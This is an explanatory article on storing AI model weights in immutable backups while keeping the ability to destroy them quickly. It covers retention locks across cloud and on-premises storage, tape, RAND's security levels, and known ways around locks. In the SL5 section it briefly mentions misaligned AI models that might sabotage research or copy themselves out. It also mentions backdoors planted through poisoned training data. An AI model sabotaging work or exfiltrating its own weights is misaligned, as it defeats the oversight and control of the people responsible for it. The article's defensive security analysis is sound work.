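# Immutable backups and the ability to destroy AI model weights

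## Why model weights need both undeletable backups and a way to be destroyed

An immutable backup is a copy of data that nobody can change or delete for a set time, whatever passwords they hold. Organisations keep such copies because intruders often wipe or encrypt everything they can reach, including backups. An AI laboratory's model weights are some of its most valuable data, so it has reason to protect them this way. But the laboratory may also have to destroy the weights, perhaps quickly, and in the simplest designs even the owner cannot delete an immutable backup before the set time ends.

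### Weights, checkpoints, backups and keys

A neural network, the type of program behind current AI systems, runs its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the network performs well. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and the code that runs the model has the model. A report on weight theft by the US research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of the largest models' weights at terabytes. A thief would have trouble copying that much data unnoticed, but the developer can keep spare copies without much difficulty.

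During training, the laboratory periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint often includes the optimizer state, a running record that the training procedure needs to resume where it stopped. If a machine fails in week six, engineers reload the latest checkpoint and lose hours of work instead of six weeks.

A backup is a separate copy of the working data. Almost any backup protects against a failed disk, but ransomware is harder to guard against because the attackers choose what to destroy. They encrypt or delete a victim's data and demand payment for its return. Typically, they steal an employee's login, use it to work their way up to an administrator's account, and delete the contents of the backup server before encrypting the live data. They delete the backups first because a victim who can restore the data has little reason to pay. An ordinary backup is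 therefore only as secure as the administrator account that manages it, whereas an immutable backup cannot be deleted from that account.

Some attackers want to destroy data rather than make money. RAND's collection of real-world attacks includes the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, a "wiper" (malicious software that destroys data) that cost its victims an estimated $10 billion or more in total. Neither attack targeted model weights, but the same methods would work on a checkpoint because it is a file like any other.

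Encryption can be used to destroy weights deliberately, but it can also cause their accidental loss. Encrypted data looks like random noise to anyone without the key, a short secret number that reverses the encryption. A ransomware attacker encrypts the victim's files and keeps the key. A careful laboratory encrypts its own weights so that a thief who copies the disk can't read them. RAND calls for keys of at least 256 bits, held in a dedicated key management system, from the second of its five security levels upward. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, whereas the weights it protects may fill terabytes. Destroying every copy of the key makes all of those weights unreadable at once, which engineers call cryptographic erasure. A laboratory that accidentally loses the only key to a checkpoint can't read it either, and unlike a ransomware victim, it has no attacker who might return the key for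 payment.

### Losing a checkpoint, or being unable to lose one

Losing a finished checkpoint is expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. To replace the weights, the laboratory also needs the training data, the exact methods and a large block of computing time, all at once. If an attacker destroyed the data and code along with the checkpoint, the laboratory may be unable to retrain the model even if it has the money.

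The opposite danger is a checkpoint that someone else can obtain and the laboratory cannot delete. A thief avoids nearly all of the cost of making the model. RAND listed only two things the thief would still need: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture (the layout of its calculations), which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief may be able to infer from them. RAND estimated the running cost at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

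The owner also cannot undo a theft. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Once copies are circulating, deleting the laboratory's own copies does not help. Destroying the weights protects against theft only if it happens first, so speed matters as much as thoroughness.

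Whether loss or theft deserves more weight depends on the checkpoint. For most checkpoints, loss is probably the likelier harm. Ransomware is common, and RAND could name very few leaks of leading models, though this is weak evidence because very few organisations had such models to leak. For a model with dangerous capabilities, theft deserves more weight. The laboratory itself bears the loss of a checkpoint, in money and months of work, but a stolen one may harm people who had no say in how it was stored, and retraining cannot undo that harm. RAND similarly noted that public security is a reason to protect weights beyond the commercial one. A laboratory that considered only its own finances would tend to make too many checkpoints undeletable for too long.

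Neither worry applies to model weights that a laboratory has published for anyone to download. Other people's copies serve as a backup of sorts, and deleting the laboratory's own copy does not destroy them.

### Occasions for destroying weights

The most ordinary reason to delete a checkpoint is to leave fewer copies to steal. RAND warned that thieves can still take the weights from an otherwise well-defended laboratory if a less secure copy exists somewhere, so it also wants laboratories to limit and track copies. Backups add copies, and a laboratory that keeps each checkpoint at three sites has three places to guard. It must also guard old intermediate checkpoints, many of which will never be useful to anyone except a thief.

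A more serious reason to destroy weights is that a model turns out to be dangerous, or that the laboratory withdraws it for some other fault. The fault may come to light only after the checkpoint is in locked storage. RAND described the assessment of large-scale risk from a model as a nascent field, and a laboratory that backs up during training locks checkpoints before anyone has finished testing them. An attacker may also have poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. If that checkpoint stays among the backups, an engineer may one day restore it by mistake. A faulty model is also evidence, however, and investigators may want to study it before anyone destroys it. This is a reason to keep it under close guard for a while, but a weaker one the more dangerous the model is.

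Courts and regulators can order a company to delete data, including models, and they can also order it to preserve them.

Attackers may also seize the building where the weights are stored. RAND's examples of physical attack include press reports of masked thieves storming a Chicago colocation centre (a site where many firms house their servers) in 2007, Myanmar's military moving in on the country's telecoms sector, and the Ukrainian nuclear plant that the head of the UN's nuclear agency called "out of control" in 2022. None of these involved an AI laboratory, but they show that armed people sometimes take over sites full of valuable equipment, and that staff may get little warning. Immutability doesn't help the owner in such a case, because the backups still can't be deleted after someone else takes the building. Only encryption, with the key stored elsewhere, would keep the contents from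 the new occupants.

How quickly the owner must destroy the weights depends on the case. Routine deletion can wait three months for a lock to expire. If the model is dangerous, each week of delay gives someone more time to steal it. Staff who are about to lose control of a building may have only an hour.

### Immutable backup and irretrievable deletion in the same guidance

Official advice contains both demands, and in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* they appear a few lines apart. The US National Security Agency issued the document in April 2024 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

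Under a heading on high availability and disaster recovery, the agencies tell organisations to use an immutable backup storage system so that "every object, especially log data", cannot change. They qualify this with "depending on the requirements of the system". Under the next heading, on planning for secure deletion, they call for "autonomous and irretrievable deletion" once a process that exposes data or models has finished. This should leave no trace of items such as cryptographic keys and the models used in training and validation.

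Taken literally, the two instructions cannot both apply to the same file, because a copy in immutable storage would remain after the deletion. The agencies most likely had different files in mind, in which case the instructions are largely compatible. The backup advice singles out logs, which an intruder would want to edit and which nobody needs to destroy in an emergency. The deletion advice is about leftover files, such as the temporary copy of a model that a validation job leaves on a server.

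That still leaves no rule for the master copy of a valuable model, which is too important to go without a backup but is also what a thief most wants. NSA and its partners also recommend archiving an encrypted copy of each release and being ready to roll back quickly to the last known good version, which are both reasons to keep it. They don't say which instruction takes priority when a model that belongs in immutable storage today has to be destroyed next week. They tie deletion to the end of a process, so they have no procedure for an owner who decides halfway through that a model should not exist, and they set no time limit for deleting it. The backup advice is based on Australian-led guidance from 2024 and the deletion advice on a British set of machine-learning security principles from 2022, which may be why nobody reconciled them.

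NSA and its partners wrote for organisations that run AI systems "designed and developed by another entity", on their own premises or in a private cloud. A hospital that runs a bought-in model can usually get a fresh copy from the supplier, so irretrievably deleting its own copy does it little harm. The deletion also doesn't eliminate the model, because the supplier still has it. A laboratory that trained the model may hold the only copy, so deleting that copy could destroy the model for good. The two instructions therefore conflict most for developers, who were not the agencies' intended audience.

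### Two frameworks for frontier laboratories

Since 2024, laboratories that train the most advanced models have had more specific guidance from a RAND report. The report is based on interviews with more than 30 experts and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers that the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who spray untargeted attacks |
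| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, asking for a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to be secure. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet build one.

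RAND's security levels measure resistance to theft. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and set aside their integrity (that nobody has tampered with them) and availability (that the owner can get at them when needed), though it agreed that both matter. A laboratory at SL3 has therefore prepared for the same criminal groups that run ransomware, but with measures meant to stop them from copying weights. Many of those measures, such as strict control over who can reach the storage, would also hinder a saboteur, but they don't ensure that the weights survive one who gets through. Backup appears once in RAND's summary lists, at SL1, where it means tools for quickly removing compromised devices or accounts. The nearest thing to immutable storage is for logs, as in the NSA paper. SL2 requires laboratories to record all sensitive interactions in a system that allows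 writing but no editing.

RAND's highest security level, SL5, ranks security well above availability. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to find the bug behind a critical fault in the production system. SL5 also includes an irrecoverable key policy, under which nobody can recover a lost key by another route. Anyone who adopts these rules accepts that the laboratory will sometimes lose access to its own model. That is the right choice if theft is the only harm considered. It looks much riskier when somebody is trying to destroy the weights, because an attacker who destroys an irrecoverable key also destroys every checkpoint that depends on it.

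In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) use the name of RAND's highest security level but widen its meaning. They wrote the draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Their stated objectives are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a laboratory's critical assets. They do not rank the three, because they expect hostile states to want the most capable models for themselves "or prevent rivals from doing so", and a state with the second aim can destroy a model without stealing it. They also count misaligned AI models among the threats, since such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but they leave specific measures against this to later revisions.

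*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. When a laboratory says it is working towards SL5, it therefore matters which version it means, because a laboratory could meet the 2024 benchmark, which is about theft, and still lose all its weights to wiper malware.

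Thiergart and colleagues have yet to turn the wider aim into requirements. Their draft builds on the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency, but its ten families of controls omit the two NIST families that deal directly with backup and destruction. These are contingency planning, which includes backup and recovery, and media protection, which includes wiping disks and tapes before reuse or disposal. The draft doesn't cover this material elsewhere. Its controls on communications protection deal with network boundaries, encrypted links and the storage of keys in hardware, and its controls on system integrity deal with malicious input, start-up checks and signed code. None of them requires a backup of the weights or a procedure for destroying a key. The draft comes closest when it remarks that an AI chip might respond to physical tampering with "zeroization",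 which means erasing the sensitive data inside it.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the draft as a partial overlay that covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, so it would be unfair to call the lack of backup rules an oversight. They intend the full standard to build on existing government baselines for high-security systems, which may supply those rules. But rules written for ordinary government data will not by themselves resolve the conflict between preserving weights and being able to destroy them, because few government files are both irreplaceable and too dangerous to leave unsecured.

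One of the draft's measures shows how the conflict will come up in practice. Thiergart and colleagues put the weights inside isolated zones, each in a single building, and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. They leave the limit open, but at one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about 23 days to copy out. That would slow down a thief, but it would slow down an off-site backup just as much. The draft instead sends bulk transfers out on encrypted physical media, and destroying the weights would then require someone to find and wipe every drive that had left the building.

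The draft also calls for two authorised people to approve privileged operations on the protected models and their keys. This makes sabotage by one person harder, but it also delays the owner until a second person can be found. In its commentary on this control, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of such delays where public safety requires an immediate response.

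### Two questions to ask of any design

Nearly every protective measure for stored weights involves some trade-off between preventing deletion and letting the owner destroy them. The trade-off is visible in what an attacker must control to destroy the data and how long the owner needs to destroy it.

If a checkpoint is on an ordinary file server, an attacker needs only one administrator's password to delete it, and the owner can delete it in minutes. If it is on a tape in a locked vault with no network connection, the attacker has to get into the vault, and the owner has to send somebody there. If it is in storage that forbids deletion for 90 days, with no exceptions, no stolen password is enough to delete it, but the owner can't delete it either. A laboratory that finds on day 10 that the model is dangerous has to guard the file for another 80 days before it can delete it.

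The answer to the second question is the time to destroy, which is the time from the decision to delete a checkpoint until no usable copy remains. For a laboratory that keeps all three copies, this is 80 days, even though destroying the file server's copy takes only a few minutes.

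## How retention locks and air gaps stop administrators from deleting data

Storage that forbids deletion for 90 days, with no exceptions, is a standard commercial product. Several other storage makers have copied the rules of S3 Object Lock, a version from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. S3 stores files, called objects, in containers called buckets.

### What happens to a checkpoint under S3 Object Lock

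Suppose a laboratory sets up an S3 bucket that locks every new file in compliance mode for 90 days, then uploads a checkpoint. Object Lock works only in buckets that keep every version of a file, so S3 saves the upload as a new version with its own ID. It sets a retain-until date 90 days after the version's creation and records it in the version's metadata (the details S3 keeps about a file). The lock covers only that version, as AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains. If an engineer uploads another file under the same name on day 15, S3 accepts it as a second version with its own lock, and the first version keeps its original date.

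The laboratory can also give a single file its own retention date, which overrides the bucket's default. This is convenient, but a careless script can upload a checkpoint with a one-day lock even when the default is longer. AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* therefore recommends a separate policy that rejects uploads with the wrong settings.

A permanent delete request includes the version's ID, and S3 rejects it with an "access denied" error while the lock lasts. A simple delete request includes only the file's name. S3 reports success but only adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the file's current version and hides the checkpoint from anyone who requests it by name. Anyone with permission to read the checkpoint can still fetch it by its version ID. AWS has a support article for customers puzzled that they can "delete" locked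 files. This behaviour is harmless for a laboratory under attack, but an engineer trying to destroy a dangerous model could see the success message and report that the weights are gone.

In compliance mode, no user can overwrite or delete the version before its date, shorten the period or switch to a weaker mode. This includes the root user, the all-powerful identity that comes with every AWS account. The only change S3 allows is a later date, and anyone with permission to set retention can make it. (Governance mode, the weaker alternative, has an override for users with a special permission.)

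A legal hold also blocks deletion, but it has no end date and lasts until a user with the relevant permission removes it. Retention periods and legal holds work independently, so if a version has both, S3 will not delete it until the retention period has ended and someone has lifted the hold. AWS suggests legal holds when nobody knows how long the data must stay, as in an audit. A legal hold alone is poor protection against ransomware, because an intruder who controls an administrator's account can usually grant that account any permission it lacks, lift the hold and delete the file. The retention date protects better because no permission overrides it.

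A retention lock does not stop anyone from reading a checkpoint, so the file still needs encryption. S3 does not let users change an object's encryption while it is locked, so the laboratory must choose the key before it uploads the checkpoint.

### Event holds

AWS added a third option, the event hold, in September 2026 (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). An event hold combines an open-ended hold with a waiting period that begins when somebody releases it. While a 30-day event hold is on, the earliest possible deletion date is always 30 days away. When a user releases the hold, S3 fixes the date at 30 days after the release. In compliance mode, nobody can then move that date earlier.

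A fixed lock gives less protection as its end date approaches. On day 89, a 90-day lock protects a checkpoint for only one more day. To keep a file safe indefinitely, customers had to extend the lock on a schedule, with a separate request for each file every time. An event hold gives the same protection for as long as it is on. An intruder who releases it still has to wait 30 days before deleting the file, and in that time the laboratory can notice, recover its data and put on a new hold. AWS describes this use as a ransomware recovery window.

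The time needed to destroy the model also stays the same. Whether the laboratory decides to destroy it in its first week or its third year, it must release the hold and wait 30 days. That is shorter than the wait under a long fixed lock, but longer than the wait under a short one that is about to expire. AWS allows waiting periods from one day to 100 years, but the choice is hard to undo. If a laboratory picks two years, then finds that the model is dangerous and cuts the period to one day, it must still wait about two years, because S3 never moves an existing date back.

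### Financial rules that ruled out an exit

Some companies sell storage whose contents even the owner cannot delete. These features came out of financial regulation, where the owner was one of the people the lock had to stop from deleting data.

In 1997, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended Rule 17a-4 to let broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or themselves) keep their required records electronically. Its proposal had centred on optical discs that can be written only once, the original meaning of "write once, read many", or WORM. The final rule required firms to keep records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format" but did not name a technology. Firms had to keep the records for as long as the law required, which was three years for many of them.

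Vendors later asked whether ordinary magnetic disks, which are rewritable, would qualify if software prevented the rewriting. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted this if the controls were built into the system's hardware and software and prevented deletion until the retention period ended. The SEC described systems that blocked deletion "by any manner of intervention" and whose protective codes nobody could turn off. It excluded systems that relied on passwords, approval policies or other outside controls, because those "only mitigate the risk" of deletion.

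The SEC mentioned recent cases in which broker-dealers had deleted emails. An approval policy can't stop a firm from destroying evidence against itself, since the firm's own managers would do the approving. An emergency exception allowing deletion would have defeated the purpose, and there was little need for one, because protecting the public doesn't require destroying a three-year-old trade confirmation within the hour.

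In the same document, the SEC thought it prudent for a system to permanently keep any record without a stated expiry date. That default is sensible for a ledger, but a model checkpoint stored that way could never be deleted. The SEC also told firms to make sure they could keep records past the normal period, for example after a subpoena, which legal holds allow them to do.

Vendors designed their products around SEC Rule 17a-4(f). Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, assesses whether a product can satisfy it. AWS's *Amazon Glacier Receives Third-Party Assessment for SEC Rule 17a-4(f) from Cohasset Associates* (2015) announced an early result for a cloud archive. Microsoft hired the same firm to assess its own locks, and says it targeted these financial rules because they are the most prescriptive in the world.

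WORM storage is no longer compulsory even for broker-dealers. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes an alternative, in force since January 2023, under which a firm may use a system that allows deletion as long as its audit trail can re-create the original record. This doesn't help a laboratory that wants to destroy weights, because weights that the system can re-create have not been destroyed. The rule does not apply to AI laboratories as such, so a laboratory that turns on compliance mode has usually chosen a lock designed for other firms' recordkeeping requirements.

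### Locks in other clouds and in backup vaults

In Microsoft's cloud, Azure, a new retention policy starts out unlocked, and an administrator can still shorten or delete it. Microsoft recommends using unlocked policies only for short tests and locking them promptly, typically within 24 hours. Once a policy is locked, an administrator can lengthen the retention period but never reduce it. A policy that covers a whole container of files can be extended five times over its lifetime, but a policy on a single version of a file has no such limit. Periods run from one day to 400 years. Azure also offers legal holds, which work much like those in S3.

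Google Cloud's equivalent, Bucket Lock, sets a minimum age that files, including those already in the bucket, must reach before anyone can delete them. In Google Cloud's example, a one-year policy prevents anyone from deleting a month-old file for another 11 months. A laboratory that locks a bucket to protect this week's checkpoint may therefore have to keep older ones that it had planned to delete. Locking the policy is irreversible, and the maximum retention period is 100 years.

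Google Cloud also protects the encryption keys of locked files. If a customer encrypts the files with a key in Google's key management service, the customer can't destroy that version of the key until the files' retention period ends. This stops an attacker from destroying the key, but it also stops the owner from destroying it to make the files unreadable (cryptographic erasure).

AWS Backup, a separate service from S3, stores backups of databases, virtual disks and other systems in vaults. Each backup gets its retention period when the service creates it, and a vault lock in compliance mode then stops anyone from shortening that period or deleting the backup. The lock starts with a grace time of at least three days, during which an administrator can still remove it. After that, according to AWS, neither users nor AWS can change it. The grace time applies once to the whole vault, so a checkpoint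 backed up after it ends is locked immediately.

AWS Backup will keep a backup forever if its retention is set to "Always" when the vault lock's three-day grace time ends. The lock can include a maximum retention period, which blocks new backups with longer retention but doesn't affect backups already in the vault. A laboratory should therefore check for backups set to "Always" before the grace time ends.

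The vault lock also leaves a gap that matters more for model weights than for most data. It controls actions taken through AWS Backup, but users can still share copies of virtual disks with other people through Amazon's computing service. Someone could easily leak a checkpoint that the lock prevents anyone from deleting. AWS describes how to deny the sharing permission separately.

Protecting a backup from deletion doesn't guarantee that it can be restored. Users can disable some backups in a locked vault, which blocks recovery until someone enables them again. A laboratory that relies on a locked copy has to check regularly that the copy loads.

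### Locks on storage the laboratory runs itself

Many organisations keep data on their own disks and use a lock supplied by the storage vendor. One such vendor, VAST Data, offers compliance mode, governance mode and legal holds under nearly the same rules as AWS, and its *S3 Object Locking Overview* refers readers to the AWS documentation for details. Once an administrator enables locking, nobody can disable it. A locked bucket also can't be shared over the common file-sharing protocols NFS and SMB. If training jobs save checkpoints over either protocol, the laboratory has to copy them into a locked bucket, and the unlocked originals can be attacked or stolen until somebody deletes them.

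NetApp, another storage vendor, calls its lock SnapLock. According to NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP SnapLock*, Compliance mode protects data at the disk level, and administrators can't delete a locked file, destroy the volume that contains it or reinitialise the disks, which would wipe them. Enterprise mode lets a designated administrator delete files early and records the deletion. NetApp stresses that SnapLock combines hardware and software, and links this to the strict WORM rules, in line with the SEC's 2003 terms.

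SnapLock Compliance gives a much weaker guarantee on Cloud Volumes ONTAP, the version of NetApp's system that runs on rented cloud storage. NetApp's *Is it possible to delete a SnapLock Compliance aggregate/Volume?* acknowledges that an administrator can delete a whole volume there, even if it holds files whose retention has not expired. Someone with control of the underlying cloud account can also remove the storage directly. The lock protects individual files from changes, but it doesn't stop the people who run the system from deleting the storage that holds them. Anyone comparing products has to find out who controls the storage beneath the lock, because the name of the mode doesn't show this.

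A vendor can remove the most powerful administrator account, root, from its own machines. Dell's SmartLock compliance mode does this on a storage cluster, and according to Dell's *OneFS 7.0 and later*, removing the product's licence does not restore root access. The remaining administrator account can't delete locked files. Someone with root access might have been able to bypass the lock, for example by writing to the disks directly.

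### Tape and air gaps

Magnetic tape protects data much more simply. A machine writes the backup to a cartridge, and someone takes the cartridge out of the drive and puts it on a shelf. No software can erase it there because no computer is connected to it. This physical air gap protects against stolen passwords, malicious administrators and software bugs. But the laboratory must connect the tape to write to it, and an intruder already inside the network can corrupt the backup before it reaches the tape. Keeping several generations of tapes helps because the older cartridges on the shelf stay safe.

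Some tape cartridges are write-once, so a drive will not overwrite them, even by accident. They can still be physically destroyed, for example by shredding.

Tape needs no expiry date, so the time it takes to destroy every copy depends on how long it takes to reach the cartridges. That may be an hour for a vault down the corridor and several days for copies in other countries. Nobody can speed this up remotely, and anyone who seizes the vault can carry the tape away.

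Vendors also use the term "air gap" for backups on ordinary networked storage. In this arrangement, called a logical air gap, the backup is usually in a separate account with its own logins, and software blocks all traffic except when a copy is due. An intruder who takes over the laboratory's main account cannot reach the backup. But this protection depends on the software and the separate logins. Anyone who obtains the second set of logins can reach the backup from anywhere, so vendors tend to add a retention lock.

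Logical and physical air gaps therefore have very different effects on how long it takes to destroy a backup. With a logical gap and no lock, the owner can delete the backup within minutes, as can anyone who breaks into the second account. With a logical gap and a compliance lock, the owner must wait for the lock to expire, just as they would without a gap. With a physical gap, the owner has to travel to the vault instead of waiting. This is an advantage of tape for a laboratory that can keep its vault guarded and nearby, but the laboratory must trust the people who hold the vault's keys, since any one of them could destroy the only good copy.

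### Routes to early deletion that remain

Every lock depends on something outside it. The table lists who can destroy the data before its retention period ends. It omits software faults, which can affect any of the locks.

| Mechanism | Who can delete early | Route | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold alone | Anyone with permission to remove holds | Remove the hold, then delete | Control over permissions |
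| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Whoever can close the AWS account | Close the account and wait 90 days | AWS's software and account rules |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Administrators during the grace time, then whoever can close the account | Remove the lock and delete, or close the account and wait 90 days | AWS's software and account rules |
| Azure, locked policy | No user | None by command | Microsoft's software and the customer's contract |
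| Google Cloud, locked bucket | Project owners and others who can remove liens | Remove the lien, then delete the project | Google's software and control of the project |
| VAST Data, compliance mode | People with access to the machines | Destroy the hardware | The vendor's software and physical security |
| SnapLock Compliance on the laboratory's hardware | People with access to the machines | Destroy the hardware | NetApp's software, its clocks and physical security |
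| SnapLock in Cloud Volumes ONTAP | Storage or cloud administrators | Delete the volume or the storage beneath it | Trust in those administrators |
| Offline tape | People with access to the vault | Wipe or destroy the cartridge | Physical security |

The one way AWS documents to delete a file in compliance mode before its retention date is to close the account that holds it. For a standalone account, the root user does this on a web page and types the account number to confirm. For an account in a company-wide group, an administrator of the group can do it, including from the command line. AWS then suspends the account for 90 days, during which the owner can reopen it. After that, AWS deletes the contents, even if a vault lock was in place.

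Closing the account therefore deletes the data sooner only if the lock has more than 90 days left. But it cuts off access long before the data disappears, because nobody can read the contents of a closed account without reopening it. The closure can take several hours to reach every AWS service, and those hours may matter more than the 90 days if the worry is a thief with a stolen login.

Closing an account also destroys everything else in it, so a laboratory that wants to keep this option would have to put its locked checkpoints in separate accounts, perhaps one for each model. AWS lets a group close up to 10% of its accounts in 30 days, or ten if that is more.

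An attacker could also close the account. The 90 days should give the laboratory time to reopen it, but the laboratory has to contact AWS Support, and AWS requires payment of any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. A laboratory that notices on day 60 with an unpaid bill may be too late. The root login therefore needs more protection than one might expect, given that it normally can't delete locked files.

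The other large clouds handle closure differently. Azure blocks deletion of a storage account while it contains protected files, according to Microsoft. If the customer stops paying, the contract's normal terms on data retention apply, so the lock does not oblige Microsoft to keep storing the file for free. In Google Cloud, a locked bucket puts a lien (a block on deletion) on the project that contains it. But according to Google's documentation, project owners can remove liens and then delete the project, so an attacker who captures an owner's login can too. On paper, this makes Google's lock the weakest of the three against a top-level administrator.

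A laboratory that owns its storage can remove the disks and destroy them, and no compliance mode prevents this. This also destroys any other data on those disks. A cloud customer can't destroy the disks, because the provider owns the machines and the customer generally can't tell which disks hold its data.

**Tampering with the clock.** A retention lock compares a stored date with the current time, so anyone who can move the clock forward can make the lock expire early. A cloud customer can't change the provider's clock, but the administrator of a storage system in the laboratory's own building might be able to change the time on it. NetApp uses special compliance clocks to guard against this. Each machine has one, and each new volume copies its starting time from the machine's clock and then keeps its own, which determines when the volume's locks expire. If a site fails and the volume moves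 to another, the volume's clock keeps running there. If it stopped, files would stay locked past their dates. A laboratory that builds its own lock on an ordinary server, where an administrator can set the time, has neither a provider-controlled clock nor a compliance clock.

**Software faults.** In August 2021, Casey Bodley, a developer of Ceph, reported a flaw in its version of Object Lock. Ceph is open-source storage software with a gateway that accepts the same commands as S3. *s3 object lock* (Bodley, 2021) describes how a user could ask the gateway to change a file's lock from compliance mode to governance mode. S3 rejects such a request, but Ceph's gateway accepted it as long as the new retention date was no earlier than the old one. The user could then use the governance override to delete the file.

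Bodley filed the report on 3 August against version 5.0 of Red Hat's commercial edition and rated the fault as severe. Red Hat fixed it on 30 August. The report doesn't mention anyone exploiting the fault, but until the fix, a user with the right permissions could have bypassed a lock that was supposed to stop every user. Exploiting it took no special skill, and an attacker who had read the S3 manual might have found it by trying a forbidden request.

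A fault of this kind also gives the owner a way around the lock, but the owner can't rely on it because the next update may fix it. The laboratory can repeat Bodley's test by creating a bucket with locking enabled, uploading a worthless file in compliance mode and trying to change the mode. If the request succeeds, the lock is broken. The test is worth running after every major update, with a retention period of one day so that the test files don't pile up. Keeping a second locked copy on an unrelated vendor's system also helps, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both. But the laboratory then has to wait for both locks to expire before it can destroy the model.

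## Choosing which checkpoints to lock, and for how long

Because a retention lock also delays the laboratory's own deletions, the laboratory should lock only the checkpoints it could not do without, and only for as long as it would need to notice an attack and respond. It has to choose before the upload, because it can't shorten a compliance lock afterwards.

### Sorting checkpoints by cost of loss and harm from theft

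The damage from losing a checkpoint is the computing needed to get back to the same point from whatever survives. Once a training run has reached week six, the week-five checkpoint is needed only to study the run or undo a mistake. Losing the newest checkpoint means repeating the computing done since the last surviving one. Losing the final checkpoint means repeating the whole run if the laboratory has kept nothing else, but only a few days of computing if a checkpoint from near the end is safe elsewhere. One well-protected copy therefore limits the damage from losing many others.

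The harm from theft depends on what the model can do, which the laboratory may not know when it saves the checkpoint. RAND suggests that laboratories could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet, and the same default makes sense for backups. Smaller versions of a model need protection too. RAND notes that models still perform decently when engineers store each weight in only 4 bits, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. If a laboratory guards the full checkpoint but backs up a compressed one with its office files, a thief could still steal a usable model.

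| | Little harm if stolen | Serious harm if stolen |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to lose** | No lock, routine deletion | No lock, deletion as soon as the work is finished |
| **Expensive to lose** | Locked copies at several sites, with a long lock if convenient | One or two locked copies, with the shortest lock that outlasts an attack |

Checkpoints that are easy to replace but harmful if stolen are easy to overlook. To measure what a model can do, safety researchers sometimes train a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. A backup of this version is worth little because they could remake it from the main model in a few days, but a criminal might prefer it to the public model. A backup system that copies everything on the research servers and locks it for 90 days would make the copy of this version as hard to delete as the company's financial records.

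A laboratory can prevent this by keeping the locked storage separate and copying chosen checkpoints into it. In S3, for example, each class of checkpoint would have its own bucket with its own default lock. When staff can't agree on a class, they should start with the short lock, because they can extend it the next day if they were wrong.

### How many copies RAND would allow

RAND sets its main limits on copies at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A laboratory at this level keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, which may include separate copies for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights. The laboratory fixes the number of copies in advance and records the copying. At most 20 people can make copies,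 and no third-party service has access to the weights.

An ordinary backup system breaks most of these rules. It copies files on a schedule without anyone's approval, its administrators can usually copy whatever it holds, and an outside company often runs it. At SL3, those administrators would have to count towards the 20. An outside backup service would be acceptable only if the laboratory encrypted the weights first and kept the key, and even that is debatable under RAND's wording.

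RAND's examples of copying that needs approval are occasional events, such as setting up a new data centre or duplicating a production model. A training run may save hundreds of checkpoints, and an executive who has to approve every one will soon stop reviewing them. A more workable approach is to approve a fixed number of backup slots and let newer checkpoints replace older ones, but a locked checkpoint can't be replaced until its lock expires. A laboratory that locks one checkpoint a day, each for 90 days, will have 90 locked copies at each site, so the lock period and the approved number of copies together limit how often it can lock a new one.

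Each extra site also costs much more than its disks alone. At SL3, the machines that store weights may not be shared with less secure uses or with other organisations, and RAND notes that cloud providers commonly share machines between customers. At SL4, RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet its storage requirements. Encryption doesn't remove these limits, because RAND already requires it at lower levels. A laboratory aiming for SL3 or above would therefore probably have to keep its locked copies on dedicated storage, perhaps its own. A second site would also need the same guards and sweeps for intruders as the first.

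RAND's limits are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND also considered only theft, so its reasoning doesn't support keeping an extra copy. For a checkpoint that is both expensive to lose and dangerous if stolen, two locked copies on unrelated systems are probably the right number. A single copy could be lost to a fire or a software fault, and a third would add little safety while giving a thief another place to try.

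### How often attackers go after backups

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey that the security company Sophos commissioned in early 2024. According to *Rate of Ransomware Attacks Falls Slightly, But Recovery Costs Hit $2.73 million* (2024), 94% of organisations hit by ransomware in the past year said the attackers tried to compromise their backups. The attempts succeeded 57% of the time, so roughly half of all the victims had compromised backups.

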